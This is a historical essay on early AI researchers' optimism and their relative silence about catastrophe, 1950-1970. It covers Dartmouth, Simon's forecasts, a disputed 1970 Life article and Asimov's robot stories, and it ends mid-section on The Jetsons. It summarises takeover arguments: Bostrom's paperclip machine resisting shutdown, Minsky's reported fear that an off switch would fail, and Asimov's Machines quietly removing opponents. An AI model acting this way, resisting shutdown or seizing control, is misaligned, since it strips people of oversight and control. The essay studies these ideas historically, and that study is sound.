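# Why early AI researchers promised helpful machines and said little about catastrophe, 1950 to 1970

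## The new field, its people, and the claim to be explained

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. The field took its name in 1955, and its first well-known program ran in 1956. Over the next fifteen years, its founders predicted rapid success and mostly useful results, while popular culture featured friendly household robots such as Rosey, the maid in the television cartoon *The Jetsons*. Others warned during the same years that machines might take over or destroy humanity. The usual account is that these warnings came from a few scientists and many storytellers, and rarely appeared in the field's research papers. The accuracy of that account depends on whose words one reads and which fear one has in mind.

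### Computers, giant brains and cybernetics

A computer of the early 1950s filled a room, belonged to a government, a university or a large company, and mostly did arithmetic. Unlike a calculator, it had a stored program. In the design that the mathematician John von Neumann described in 1945, the machine fetches instructions, coded as numbers, from its own memory and carries them out. The same hardware can do a different job if the instructions are changed. The numbers in memory can also stand for other things, such as chess pieces or logical formulas, and AI grew out of that possibility.

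Such machines were rare and had little memory. Martin Weik's US Army inventory, *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (1955), covers 88 computers, according to Linda Hall Library's *New Acquisition*. One of them was the JOHNNIAC at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Its fast memory held 4,096 words of 40 binary digits each, or about 20 kilobytes. But the industry was growing quickly, with annual American investment in computing equipment rising from $10 million in 1953 to $100 million in 1956, according to the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (1961).

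Most people encountered computers in print, where they were often called "thinking machines" or "giant brains". *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the shared origins of AI and computer science, traces this usage to Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive who wrote the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949). Berkeley defined a mechanical brain as anything that handled information, moved it from one part of itself to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. By that standard, every computer already thought, and so did a device of relays and two light bulbs that readers could build at home. Berkeley also expected computers to match the human brain soon and eventually surpass it.

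This way of talking owed much to cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener presented in a book of that name in 1948. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the gap between a room's temperature and the set temperature and acts to close it, and a hand reaching for a glass corrects its course in much the same way. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Wiener reached the wider theory after studying feedback loops in the human body with the cardiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Cybernetics was older than AI and became partly its rival. AI researchers took over some of its topics and later drew firm boundaries to keep others out. McCarthy, who named the new field, later said he had wanted to avoid cybernetics, and to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. AI therefore began at some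 distance from Wiener, who was also the best-known scientist to warn the public about intelligent machines.

### The Dartmouth proposal

On 31 August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer's work on "artificial intelligence", the first known use of the phrase. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, wanted ten men to spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They would work from a conjecture: that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, learning included, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer, and they named seven problems:

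1. Automatic computers. The main obstacle was not the capacity of the machines but people's inability to write programs that made full use of it.
2. Language. Much of human thought might consist of manipulating words according to rules, which a computer could perhaps follow.
3. Neuron nets. How must one arrange imaginary nerve cells so that they form concepts?
4. The size of a calculation. Trying every possible answer in turn is hopelessly slow, so a theory of efficiency was necessary.
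5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and some schemes for this deserved further study.
6. Abstraction. How can a machine form general ideas from sensory and other data?
7. Randomness and creativity. Creative thinking might differ from merely competent thinking by a dose of chance, guided by intuition.

Self-improvement, which later became central to arguments for catastrophe, appears here as an ordinary research topic. In his own statement, Minsky described another ingredient of those arguments, a machine that learns to seek a goal when its trainer supplies a criterion of success or failure. A better version would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions in it before acting. Neither the joint text nor the individual statements mention any danger in these ideas. The closest they come to describing a machine out of control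 is a remark by Nathaniel Rochester of IBM about a computer that executes a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps. Rochester wrote that the result would probably be chaos until the machine did something forbidden or hit a stop instruction, which would end the experiment.

People who apply for a grant seldom discuss the harm their work might do, so its absence from the proposal is poor evidence of what the four privately believed. The proposal is better evidence of what they thought the subject included.

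McCarthy and his fellow organizers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, most of it for salaries. McCarthy later remembered the request as $15,000, a small reason for care with a history that relies heavily on recollection. The foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks, and its officer Robert Morison called the grant "a modest gamble" on ideas that were still hard to grasp. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that almost everyone came for a short stay, that those already working on AI mostly carried on with what they had been doing, and that "there was no real joint work." The name "artificial intelligence" did last. McCarthy had just edited a volume of papers with Claude Shannon, who wanted a modest title with no hint of machine intelligence. For the summer project, McCarthy decided to "nail the flag to the mast" and name the subject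 openly.

### The founders

A very small group of people founded the field. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, named it and later started the AI laboratory at Stanford. Marvin Minsky, a Harvard fellow in mathematics and neurology, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets, and in 1958 he and McCarthy founded what became the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Allen Newell of RAND was, in McCarthy's judgement, the first person to make computer-based AI a profession. Herbert Simon, a political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who studied how organisations make decisions, worked with Newell for many years. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play checkers. Their close colleagues included Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information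 theory; and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw.

This small group had a large influence on the field. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in its first decade, and between them they founded the three leading American centres for AI research and teaching. If these men did not discuss a subject, most students of AI would not have encountered it in their training.

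### What a program could do

The Logic Theorist is the best example of what made the founders confident. Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote the program in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

Its simplest method is substitution. *Principia* has an axiom that "p or p" implies p, and it defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q". Replacing p with not-p in the axiom gives "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. By the definition, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p". So a statement that implies its own denial is false, which is one of the theorems to prove.

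When substitution fails, the program works backwards from its goal. To prove q, it looks for a known theorem of the form "p implies q" and then tries to prove p; logicians call this step detachment. To prove "p implies r", it can look for a known theorem "p implies q" and then try to prove "q implies r", which is called chaining. Each new problem may lead to several more, so the search branches. The program limits the search with heuristics, rules of thumb for dropping branches that look unpromising.

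In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) reconstructed the program's history and reran its early code. The first version had no computer to run on, so Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acted as its parts and carried out the instructions by hand. A student recalled that Simon walked into class in January 1956 and announced, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." The class looked blank. The program produced its first proof on the JOHNNIAC computer that August.

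The program went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. For theorem 2.85, it found a shorter and more direct proof than the published one, and Russell "responded with delight" when Simon shared it. This was a real achievement but a narrow one, because the theorems belong to elementary logic and the program could use all the earlier theorems in the book on each attempt, whether or not it had proved them. When Moews ran the hand-simulated version on a modern machine, probably for the first time on any computer, one routine went into an endless loop, replacing a variable with an expression that contained the same variable. The techniques also disappointed when Newell and Simon extended them to other kinds of problem in a successor program, the General Problem Solver, according to Communications of the ACM.

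Somebody who had spent a week with the code would have found little to fear in it, though a reader who knew only Simon's announcement might well have wondered what a thinking machine would do next.

### The puzzle

In 2020 someone asked on an online forum why the AI pioneers of the 1940s to the 1980s seemed to care so little about the risks of AI. The questioner saw no obvious reason why nobody had written a book like *Superintelligence* in the 1950s.

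*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known case for expecting catastrophe from AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) sets out its main steps. A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Intelligence does not guarantee good aims, so a machine of any ability could have almost any goal. But most goals give a machine the same reasons to gather resources and to stop people from interfering. A superintelligent machine given the trivial task of making as many paperclips as possible would therefore have reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Bostrom writes that humans faced with such a prospect are "like small children playing with a bomb" (quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*).

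None of these steps needs a modern computer, and that gives the question its force. The questioner offered three possible answers:

- The pioneers did care and published a good deal about the risks, and the questioner simply did not know the history well enough.
- Deep down they knew that powerful AI was a long way off, whatever they said in public.
- The risks are highly counterintuitive, and it took another sixty years of thinking to understand them.

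Different evidence bears on each possibility. If the pioneers published on the risks, the publications should still exist. If they privately expected slow progress, their public forecasts should conflict with what they said among themselves. The Dartmouth proposal contains a hint of this conflict, since it expresses hope for a significant advance in one summer, while Rochester's own statement leaves open "how many years or generations" machine originality might take.

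Burden et al. give some support to the idea that the risks were too counterintuitive to see. They describe nearly all thinking about human-level AI before 2000 as speculation and date rigorous work, with tools from decision theory, to the years after. But a theory of rational choice was available in the 1950s, and Rochester borrowed terms from game theory in the proposal itself. In the 1960s, the British statistician I. J. Good also worked out much of the argument. He wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Because at least one person in the period could see the problem, its difficulty alone is a weaker explanation for the silence of others.

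One person who replied to the question doubted that there was anything to explain. They thought risk took up about the same share of writing on machine intelligence then as now, and that there is a thousand times more writing today. They gave no count to support this, but the caution is useful because a small field will leave few warnings even if its members worry as much as their successors do.

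### Which fear, and whose

A catastrophe scenario, or doomsday scenario, is a story or argument in which intelligent machines cause human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Machine takeover is the kind in which machines come to decide what happens to people, with or without violence. Many people who worried about computers in the 1950s and 1960s had other concerns.

The most familiar of these other fears was losing jobs. The mathematician Alan Turing expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines because they were afraid of being put out of work. That would be a hardship, but people would still run the world. Others feared an accidental war, which might start if a radar computer reported missiles that did not exist and a government launched its own in response. Millions might die, but because of a machine's error rather than its intelligence.

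Another fear was that people would defer to machines, as when officials approve whatever a computer recommends because nobody can check it. If the officials can no longer refuse, this becomes a catastrophe scenario in which machines take over. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), for example, a character imagines two rival powers whose strategy computers must constantly be enlarged. A parliament that stops to debate the cost risks falling behind the enemy, so parliaments eventually lose the power to decide.

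Wounded pride is a milder concern. Chess once seemed a mark of high intelligence. When programs learned to beat grandmasters, according to Communications of the ACM, people agreed that chess does not require intelligence rather than declaring computers their superiors.

Whether catastrophe was largely absent also depends on who was speaking. The claim is false for storytellers. The fear that a creation will turn on its maker runs through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, both older than the electronic computer, so writers of the 1950s and 1960s already had it to draw on. Journalists and popular writers are harder to classify. Berkeley forecast that machines would surpass the brain, but also looked forward to automatic translation, speech recognition and psychological therapy by machine.

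The scientific critics were scientists outside the founding circle who asked in public where thinking machines might lead. They included Wiener, Turing and Good, although Turing and Good hardly opposed the idea of such machines. The critics were few, but they did raise the possibility that people would lose control. The claim is most plausible for the remaining group, the founders, who also made the boldest promises.

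## What the founders predicted, and in what sense they were optimists

Calling the founders optimists could mean that they thought intelligent machines were possible, expected them soon, or expected them to do good. People often treat these beliefs as one, but someone could think intelligent machines were possible without predicting when they would arrive, or expect them soon without welcoming them.

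Two men outside the founding circle show that expecting intelligent machines soon was a separate belief from expecting them to be beneficial. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing better machines around 1978, and he was also one of the few who wrote about keeping them under control. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was less sure of the date and more optimistic about the outcome. He thought in 1960 that people might work in partnership with computers for 15 years, or for 10 or 500, before machines could do much serious thinking alone, and that those years should be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes both men in a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

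The founders clearly thought machine intelligence was possible, since the Dartmouth proposal started from that conjecture. They disagreed more about when it would arrive, and they said least about whether the results would be good.

### Simon's four predictions

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, presenting it as joint work that Simon had only delivered.

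Their argument began with a distinction. A well-structured problem has a numerical goal and a known method of calculation. Most of what managers decide is not like that. An executive who drafts a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Operations research had therefore helped the production clerk more than the vice-president. Simon and Newell thought that heuristic programs such as the Logic Theorist would change this, because they could search for answers where no reliable method existed. The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include a warning that successful examples were "still very few". Simon went on to make four predictions for the next ten years:

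- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. This took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. On a generous reading this happened in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that people had posed in the 1930s. It had certainly happened by 2026.
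- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This has no agreed date, because it depends on which critics one asks.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. This has not happened, although programs did become one common way to state a theory.

Simon then summed up: "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create." He predicted that their abilities would grow until, in a "visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This claim was much larger than the other four, and he put no date on it.

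Simon and Newell's 1957 talk is mostly about what machines could do and how soon, and the benefit they had in mind was better management. Near the end, Simon said that heuristic problem solving would force people to consider their role in a world where machines surpassed them in intellectual power and speed. He hoped a deeper understanding of the human mind would come first. Simon was publicly acknowledging that success would unsettle people's place in the world, but he did not describe machines taking control.

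Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, criticized Simon and Newell's predictions in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958). He offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell answered in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* that Bellman evidently thought their forecasts incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and they took the charges in turn. The charge of irresponsibility was about language, since Bellman objected to anyone saying that machines think, learn and create without explaining what the words meant. None of the three charges concerns what would happen if the predictions came true.

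### Forecasts of general intelligence

A program that only plays chess could not take over, so the forecasts relevant to catastrophe are those about general ability. The founders made several of these, and the table shows what each founder expected and whether he mentioned any benefit or harm in the same passage.

| Founder and year | What machines would do | By when | Benefit or harm mentioned |
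|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Handle the same range of problems as the human mind | A "visible future" | Better management; people outstripped by machines |
| Simon, 1960 | Any work that a man can do | Twenty years | A new division of labour |
| Minsky, 1961 | Perhaps surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | None |
| McCarthy, 1963, as others reported later | Be fully intelligent | Ten years | None |
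| Minsky, 1964 | Be smarter than people in many ways | Thirty years | None |
| Minsky, 1967 | Work in all but a few "compartments of intellect" | "Within a generation" | None |

Simon's twenty-year forecast is among the most quoted of these, usually without its context. Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which machines would take the tasks where their lead over people was largest and people would keep those where it was smallest. Muehlhauser doubts that the forecast was about human-level machines, because Simon expected people to go on operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. That reading may be too generous. Simon could have meant "any work" literally and still have expected people to have jobs, because comparative advantage holds even when one party is better at everything. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary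 still gains by hiring one.

The evidence for McCarthy's ten-year goal is weaker because it comes from someone else's account, published 25 years later. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963, he aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec thought plausible for the time. The account does fit how McCarthy spoke in those years. In a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, described the limits of existing programs, and McCarthy replied that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on computers as they then were.

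Minsky came closest to discussing takeover in a research paper. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) describes a visitor from another planet who hears that people must restrain mechanical brains or be overwhelmed by their might, their persuasion or the unbearable truths they reveal. The visitor also hears people denounce computers as slavish and dull. When he looks for these machines, he finds a few that prove unremarkable theorems, play games or tell hand-printed letters apart. Minsky asked whether this justified so much interest, "let alone deep concern", and answered that it did, because intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and quite possibly dominate it. He then declined to guess about the future and turned to methods of search.

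Machine takeover does appear in one of the field's main survey papers, and Minsky, its author, agreed that deep concern was reasonable. But he presented the idea as something the public hears, and gave it a few lines at the start of a long technical article. The word "dominate" is also ambiguous, because a technology can dominate an era, as steam did in the nineteenth century, without ruling people.

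Some of the founders may not have minded being surpassed by machines. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that twenty years earlier specialists spoke of replacing the human mind, a "meat machine", with more efficient electronic models, and of creating a new species for the planet. This is a recollection, and a hostile listener might have heard more than the speakers meant. If it is accurate, some researchers had thought about machines replacing human minds and regarded it as the purpose of their work. They would then have said little about catastrophe partly because they did not consider this replacement to be one.

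### The *Life* article

The most alarming words attributed to a founder appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a visit to Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a block and push it off a platform. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Then it would start to educate itself, reach genius level within months and soon have powers beyond calculation. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this wishful and many said they would need 15 years, but all agreed that the machine would come and that it could wipe out war and poverty.

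The quotations about danger go further. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a computer that could program computers would soon lead to one that could design a better computer, and that he was "afraid the spiral could get out of control". Minsky reportedly thought unplugging it would not work, because a country that relied on such a system for its defence or its economy could no more switch it off than cut off its own food supply, and the Russians were only about three years behind. Once computers had control, he warned, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," Darrach quoted him as adding, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach also reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted the control problem solved before anyone put computers in charge of essential systems.

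If Minsky said all this, then by 1970 a founder had put together much of the modern case for catastrophe, including the reason why an off switch might fail. There are good grounds for doubt, which Muehlhauser collected:

- Minsky vehemently denied making the three-to-eight-year forecast and wrote a long rebuttal of the quotations. In an interview published in 1997 he said that Darrach had made the forecast up.
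- Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the Shakey project, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that the laboratory was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything, although Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor.
- Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and thought that Shakey could explore the moon for months unaided. In fact it could barely manage a straight corridor.

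Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016. The specific denials he quotes are about the forecast, and none mentions pets. The pets remark is therefore unproven, and it would be unsafe to quote it as Minsky's. The worry behind it was familiar to Minsky, who had touched on the question of control in print in 1966. The article is better evidence about the press, since it shows that by the end of 1970 a mass-circulation magazine had attributed a takeover scenario to a leading AI researcher.

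The most sweeping benefit anyone attributed to the field in these years was that thinking machines could end war and poverty. That promise comes from the same unreliable article by Darrach as the claim about pets, so it deserves the same doubt.

### How researchers spread the idea of the thinking machine

In 1993, the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin blamed journalists like Darrach for the period's inflated picture of computers, arguing that newspapers created the image of an "awesome thinking machine" while computer scientists tried to correct it. For *Imagining the thinking machine* (2020), Natale and Ballatore read what scientists wrote for a wider public and reached a different conclusion.

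They chose *Scientific American* and the British *New Scientist*, whose readers included many scientists and engineers and whose contributors included AI researchers. They found 1,240 articles on AI and related subjects such as cybernetics through the index of *Scientific American*, and about 600 by going through every issue of *New Scientist* from its launch in 1956 to 1975. They read about 100 from each magazine closely and found three recurring patterns.

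Some writers used analogy, describing machines in words normally used for people or animals. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report on a robot with a sense of touch. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in 1955 that one can conceive of a mechanical counterpart for every human activity.

Writers also responded to present failures by predicting future success. In 1964, one contributor had no doubt that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help cure cancer, since one could describe cancer as an error in the body's control system.

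The last pattern was controversy. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a brain built from vacuum tubes and as complex as a human one would need a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara Falls to run it and all the water of the falls to cool it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such objections helped to keep the public interested in thinking machines. They compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, where believers and sceptics sustain interest in the subject by arguing with each other.

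They call the thinking machine a "myth", meaning a story that many people repeat and act on, whether or not it is true. Their main finding is that leading researchers told the story themselves. By publicly comparing their programs to minds and asking readers to judge the work by its future, the founders had already accepted that distant consequences were a fit subject for discussion. They could not easily excuse their silence about catastrophe by saying that speculation was beneath them.

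The study is weaker evidence on how often anyone discussed catastrophe. Natale and Ballatore hoped the magazines would reveal fears as well as hopes, but fear of takeover is not among the patterns they found. The controversies they describe were mostly about whether a thinking machine was possible, with some concern about jobs. But they were looking for themes and did not count warnings, so they could have left out a handful of articles that raised the alarm. They also note that they cannot say exactly who read the magazines over 25 years, and that the readership may have been too narrow to represent the public.

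### Did the founders privately expect a long wait?

The online questioner of 2020 wondered whether the pioneers privately expected a long wait. If they did, they had little reason to write about dangerous machines.

Some founders did set the danger aside because they thought it was far off, and they said so openly. Shannon wrote in 1963 about what people would do if machines became smarter than they are and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the time, he thought this problem was "a long way in the future" and might never arise. He expected remarkable progress in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from attempts to copy the brain. Samuel took a similar view in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article (Burck, 1964). He put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance that every American would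 have a heart attack on the same night.

Muehlhauser found that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought human-level machines might take only a couple of decades. The great majority of early AI papers predict no dates, and he suggests that the doubters may have had less reason to write. Only five of the 65 published forecasts he examined were made by the earliest AI scientists before 1971. The field's reputation for wild optimism therefore rests on a few men, chiefly Simon and Minsky. Muehlhauser calls his search incomplete and unsystematic, and other sceptics may turn up.

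In the earliest survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Some of the excitement had passed by then, but more than half still expected it within 50 years. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take longer.

The best evidence that the optimists had private doubts comes from McCarthy and Minsky themselves, but it was recorded only after the early forecasts had failed, when it was natural for both men to remember having been careful. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take five to 500 years. Minsky later said that he too had believed in this sort of "realism" around 1970. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy's line before 1977, or of Minsky endorsing it before 1981.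 At a conference in 2006 McCarthy said more plainly that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was "harder than we thought".

Newell knew about the difficulties as they arose. In a December 1962 paper, he admitted that most of the basic problems in organising his group's programs remained "unsolved to some extent". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus cites this as rare candour in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), his attack on the field's claims. But a researcher can know that a problem is unsolved and still expect to solve it soon.

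Simon seems to have believed his predictions. Someone who doubted a forecast would be wise to choose a date too distant for anyone to check, but Simon chose ten years. In 1958, after the Pittsburgh talk, he, Newell and Shaw wrote that it would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs to supply the extra problem-solving power they needed. In 1964, with three years left, no chess program played much better than an advanced novice, yet Simon told Burck that he stood by the predictions. He did not recant in old age, though he conceded that he had been off by a factor of four on chess, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. When the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to ask for the source of the forecast, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, commenting that "some people never seem to learn" (Rapaport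 and Simon 1998).

McCarthy bet money on his optimism. At a conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, he lost a friendly game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and bet Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The bet was about chess rather than general intelligence, but it does suggest that McCarthy believed his short-term forecasts.

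The founders also depended on grants, which gave them a reason to sound confident, and nobody can now know exactly what they believed. Still, the evidence suggests that Simon, and less clearly Minsky and McCarthy, sincerely hoped for quick success. Their silence about catastrophe therefore can't be excused on the grounds that they thought such machines were far off. Success in chess or theorem proving alone would have given them little to worry about, but the prospect of general intelligence should have worried them. Minsky was 33 when he said that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime", so he was talking about a time when he expected to be alive.

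The belief that powerful machines were far off does not seem to explain the silence about takeover. In the early 1960s, the men who expected such machines soonest tended to say less about it than those who thought them remote. Shannon and Samuel, who thought them remote, addressed the question directly. Simon predicted in his forecasts that machines would surpass people but did not say who would then be in control. Minsky agreed that there was cause for deep concern, then changed the subject.

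## Robot servants and companions, from Asimov to The Jetsons

Simon promised better management, but the public saw more attractive intelligent machines in magazines, films and television, where robots kept house and became friends. These fictional robots are a large part of why the period looks so cheerful in hindsight. Few of them came from AI researchers, and some were less reassuring than people remember.

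A robot servant does chores on someone's orders. A robot companion lives alongside people as a friend, a pet or a member of the household. A pet depends on its owner, who does not expect it to work or talk. One way to tell a servant from a companion is to ask whether its owner would accept a replacement. Most owners will swap a servant for a better model, as they would a washing machine, but a child who has lost a robot friend does not want a more efficient replacement.

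Many fictional robots are hard to classify as either servants or companions. In "Robbie", the first story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a family owns a mute robot that the manufacturer sold as a nursemaid, which makes him a servant. The father says that Robbie's only purpose is to be a child's companion. When his wife objects, he tells her, "Pretend Robbie's a dog." She then gets rid of the robot and buys their daughter Gloria a collie. Gloria likes the collie and at once wants to show it to Robbie. She grieves for him because to her he was a friend.

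### Asimov's answer to Frankenstein

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science-fiction writer, started writing about robots in 1939 because he was tired of other people's robot stories. In a passage the University of Michigan reproduces from *The Rest of the Robots*, he complained that these stories had only one plot: "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He blamed the influence of *Frankenstein* and of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers revolt and wipe out humanity.

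Asimov thought about the danger of robots as an engineer would. Designers put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers to make them safer, and he saw no reason to treat robots differently. According to an essay from Aberystwyth University, he called the unreasoning fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex" and wrote his stories to combat it by making robots "the servants, friends and allies of humanity".

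His safety valve was the Three Laws of Robotics, which he worked out with his editor, John W. Campbell, in 1940 and first stated in the story "Runaround" (1942). Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, sets them out and follows them through the stories. In substance, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
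3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Unlike people, Asimov's robots cannot decide to break their Laws, because the manufacturer builds the Laws into their brains. When Gloria's mother worries that Robbie might go berserk, her husband shivers nervously as he calls this "a mathematical impossibility".

Asimov also needed the Laws to supply him with plots, and he was relieved to find "just enough ambiguity" in them to keep doing so. In "Runaround", which Robohub summarises, two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. They give the order casually, so the Second Law pulls on him only weakly. Speedy is also an expensive model, so his makers have strengthened his Third Law to protect him. Near the selenium he meets a dangerous gas, and the Third Law drives him back until the danger fades and the order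 draws him forward again. He ends up circling at the distance where the two balance. The men break the deadlock by endangering a human life in front of him, because the First Law outranks both of the others.

Other stories depend on what the words in the laws mean. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) takes an example from *The Naked Sun* (1957), in which a detective works out how someone could use robots to attempt a murder. One robot coats an arrow with a substance it does not know is poison, and a second robot, also unaware of the poison, hands the arrow to a boy who has a reason to shoot it.

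The University of Michigan's page attributes all the evil in Asimov's robot stories to people who misuse robots or pervert the Laws. That is true of the poisoned arrow but not of Speedy or the mind-reader, because their owners mean no harm and the robots follow their rules exactly.

Asimov wanted to cure people of their fear of robots, but the last story in *I, Robot*, "The Evitable Conflict", describes a machine takeover without violence. Great computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. They have come to read the First Law as a duty to humanity as a whole, and they conclude that humanity would suffer without them. They quietly arrange for people who oppose them to lose their influence. When the head of the world government understands that people no longer control their future, he says, "How horrible!" Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist whose career links the stories, replies,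 "Perhaps how wonderful!"

*Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) points out that the Laws imply that robots are dangerous, since a harmless machine would not need them. Asimov assumed that engineers would try to deal with this danger, and he imagined how they might fail.

At least one founder of AI, Minsky, had read Asimov long before the Dartmouth workshop. He was 14 when "Runaround" appeared. The story is about safety rules that fail, but what Minsky recalled to *The New York Times* in 1992 was that he had never stopped thinking since then about how minds might work.

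Joseph Engelberger, who developed the first industrial robot, Unimate, also credited Asimov. Clarke repeats the claim that Engelberger read *I, Robot* as a teenager. Engelberger was 25 when the book came out, so this cannot be quite right, but he could have read the stories earlier in magazines.

### Robby, the *Lost in Space* robot and Astro Boy

Robby, the most famous film robot of the 1950s, obeys something very like the First Law. In *Forbidden Planet* (1956), he is mainly a servant. He cooks, drives, makes dresses for his owner's daughter and produces a large supply of bourbon for a ship's cook. The owner, Dr Morbius, shows that Robby is safe by ordering him to shoot a visitor. Robby raises the gun, then freezes and gives off sparks until Morbius cancels the order. The danger in the film comes from a monster that an alien machine creates out of Morbius's unconscious mind.

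The robot in the television series *Lost in Space* (1965 to 1968) is closer to a companion. He plays the guitar, laughs, and protects Will, the youngest member of a family stranded in space. But his friendliness depends on who programs him, and in the first episode a saboteur has programmed him to wreck the ship with the family aboard.

Osamu Tezuka's comic-book hero Astro Boy first appeared in Japan in 1952 and reached television in 1963. A scientist builds him to replace his dead son, rejects him because he does not grow, and sells him to a circus. A kinder professor takes him in, and he becomes a defender of people and robots rather than a servant or pet.

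Barthelmess and Furbach collect several explanations for why Japanese robots seem friendlier than Western ones. One is that the Abrahamic religions punish people who try to create life as God does, whereas Shinto attributes a spirit even to inanimate things. They also argue that industrialisation impoverished many European workers but made post-war Japan richer. These explanations are plausible but hard to test. They report experiments that compared Japanese and American university staff and found no difference in attitude, perhaps because all the subjects were highly educated. The origin of Tezuka's Astro Boy is also close to that of Frankenstein's creature, since both are rejected by their makers, but Astro Boy then meets somebody kind.

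### *The Jetsons*

*The Jetsons* was a cartoon comedy about an American family living about a century in the future. Hanna-Barbera, the studio behind *The Flintstones*, made 24 episodes, which the ABC network broadcast from 23 September 1962 to 3 March 1963. George Jetson's job at Spacely Space Sprockets is to push a button, and his wife, Jane, pushes buttons at home. They have two children, Judy and Elroy.

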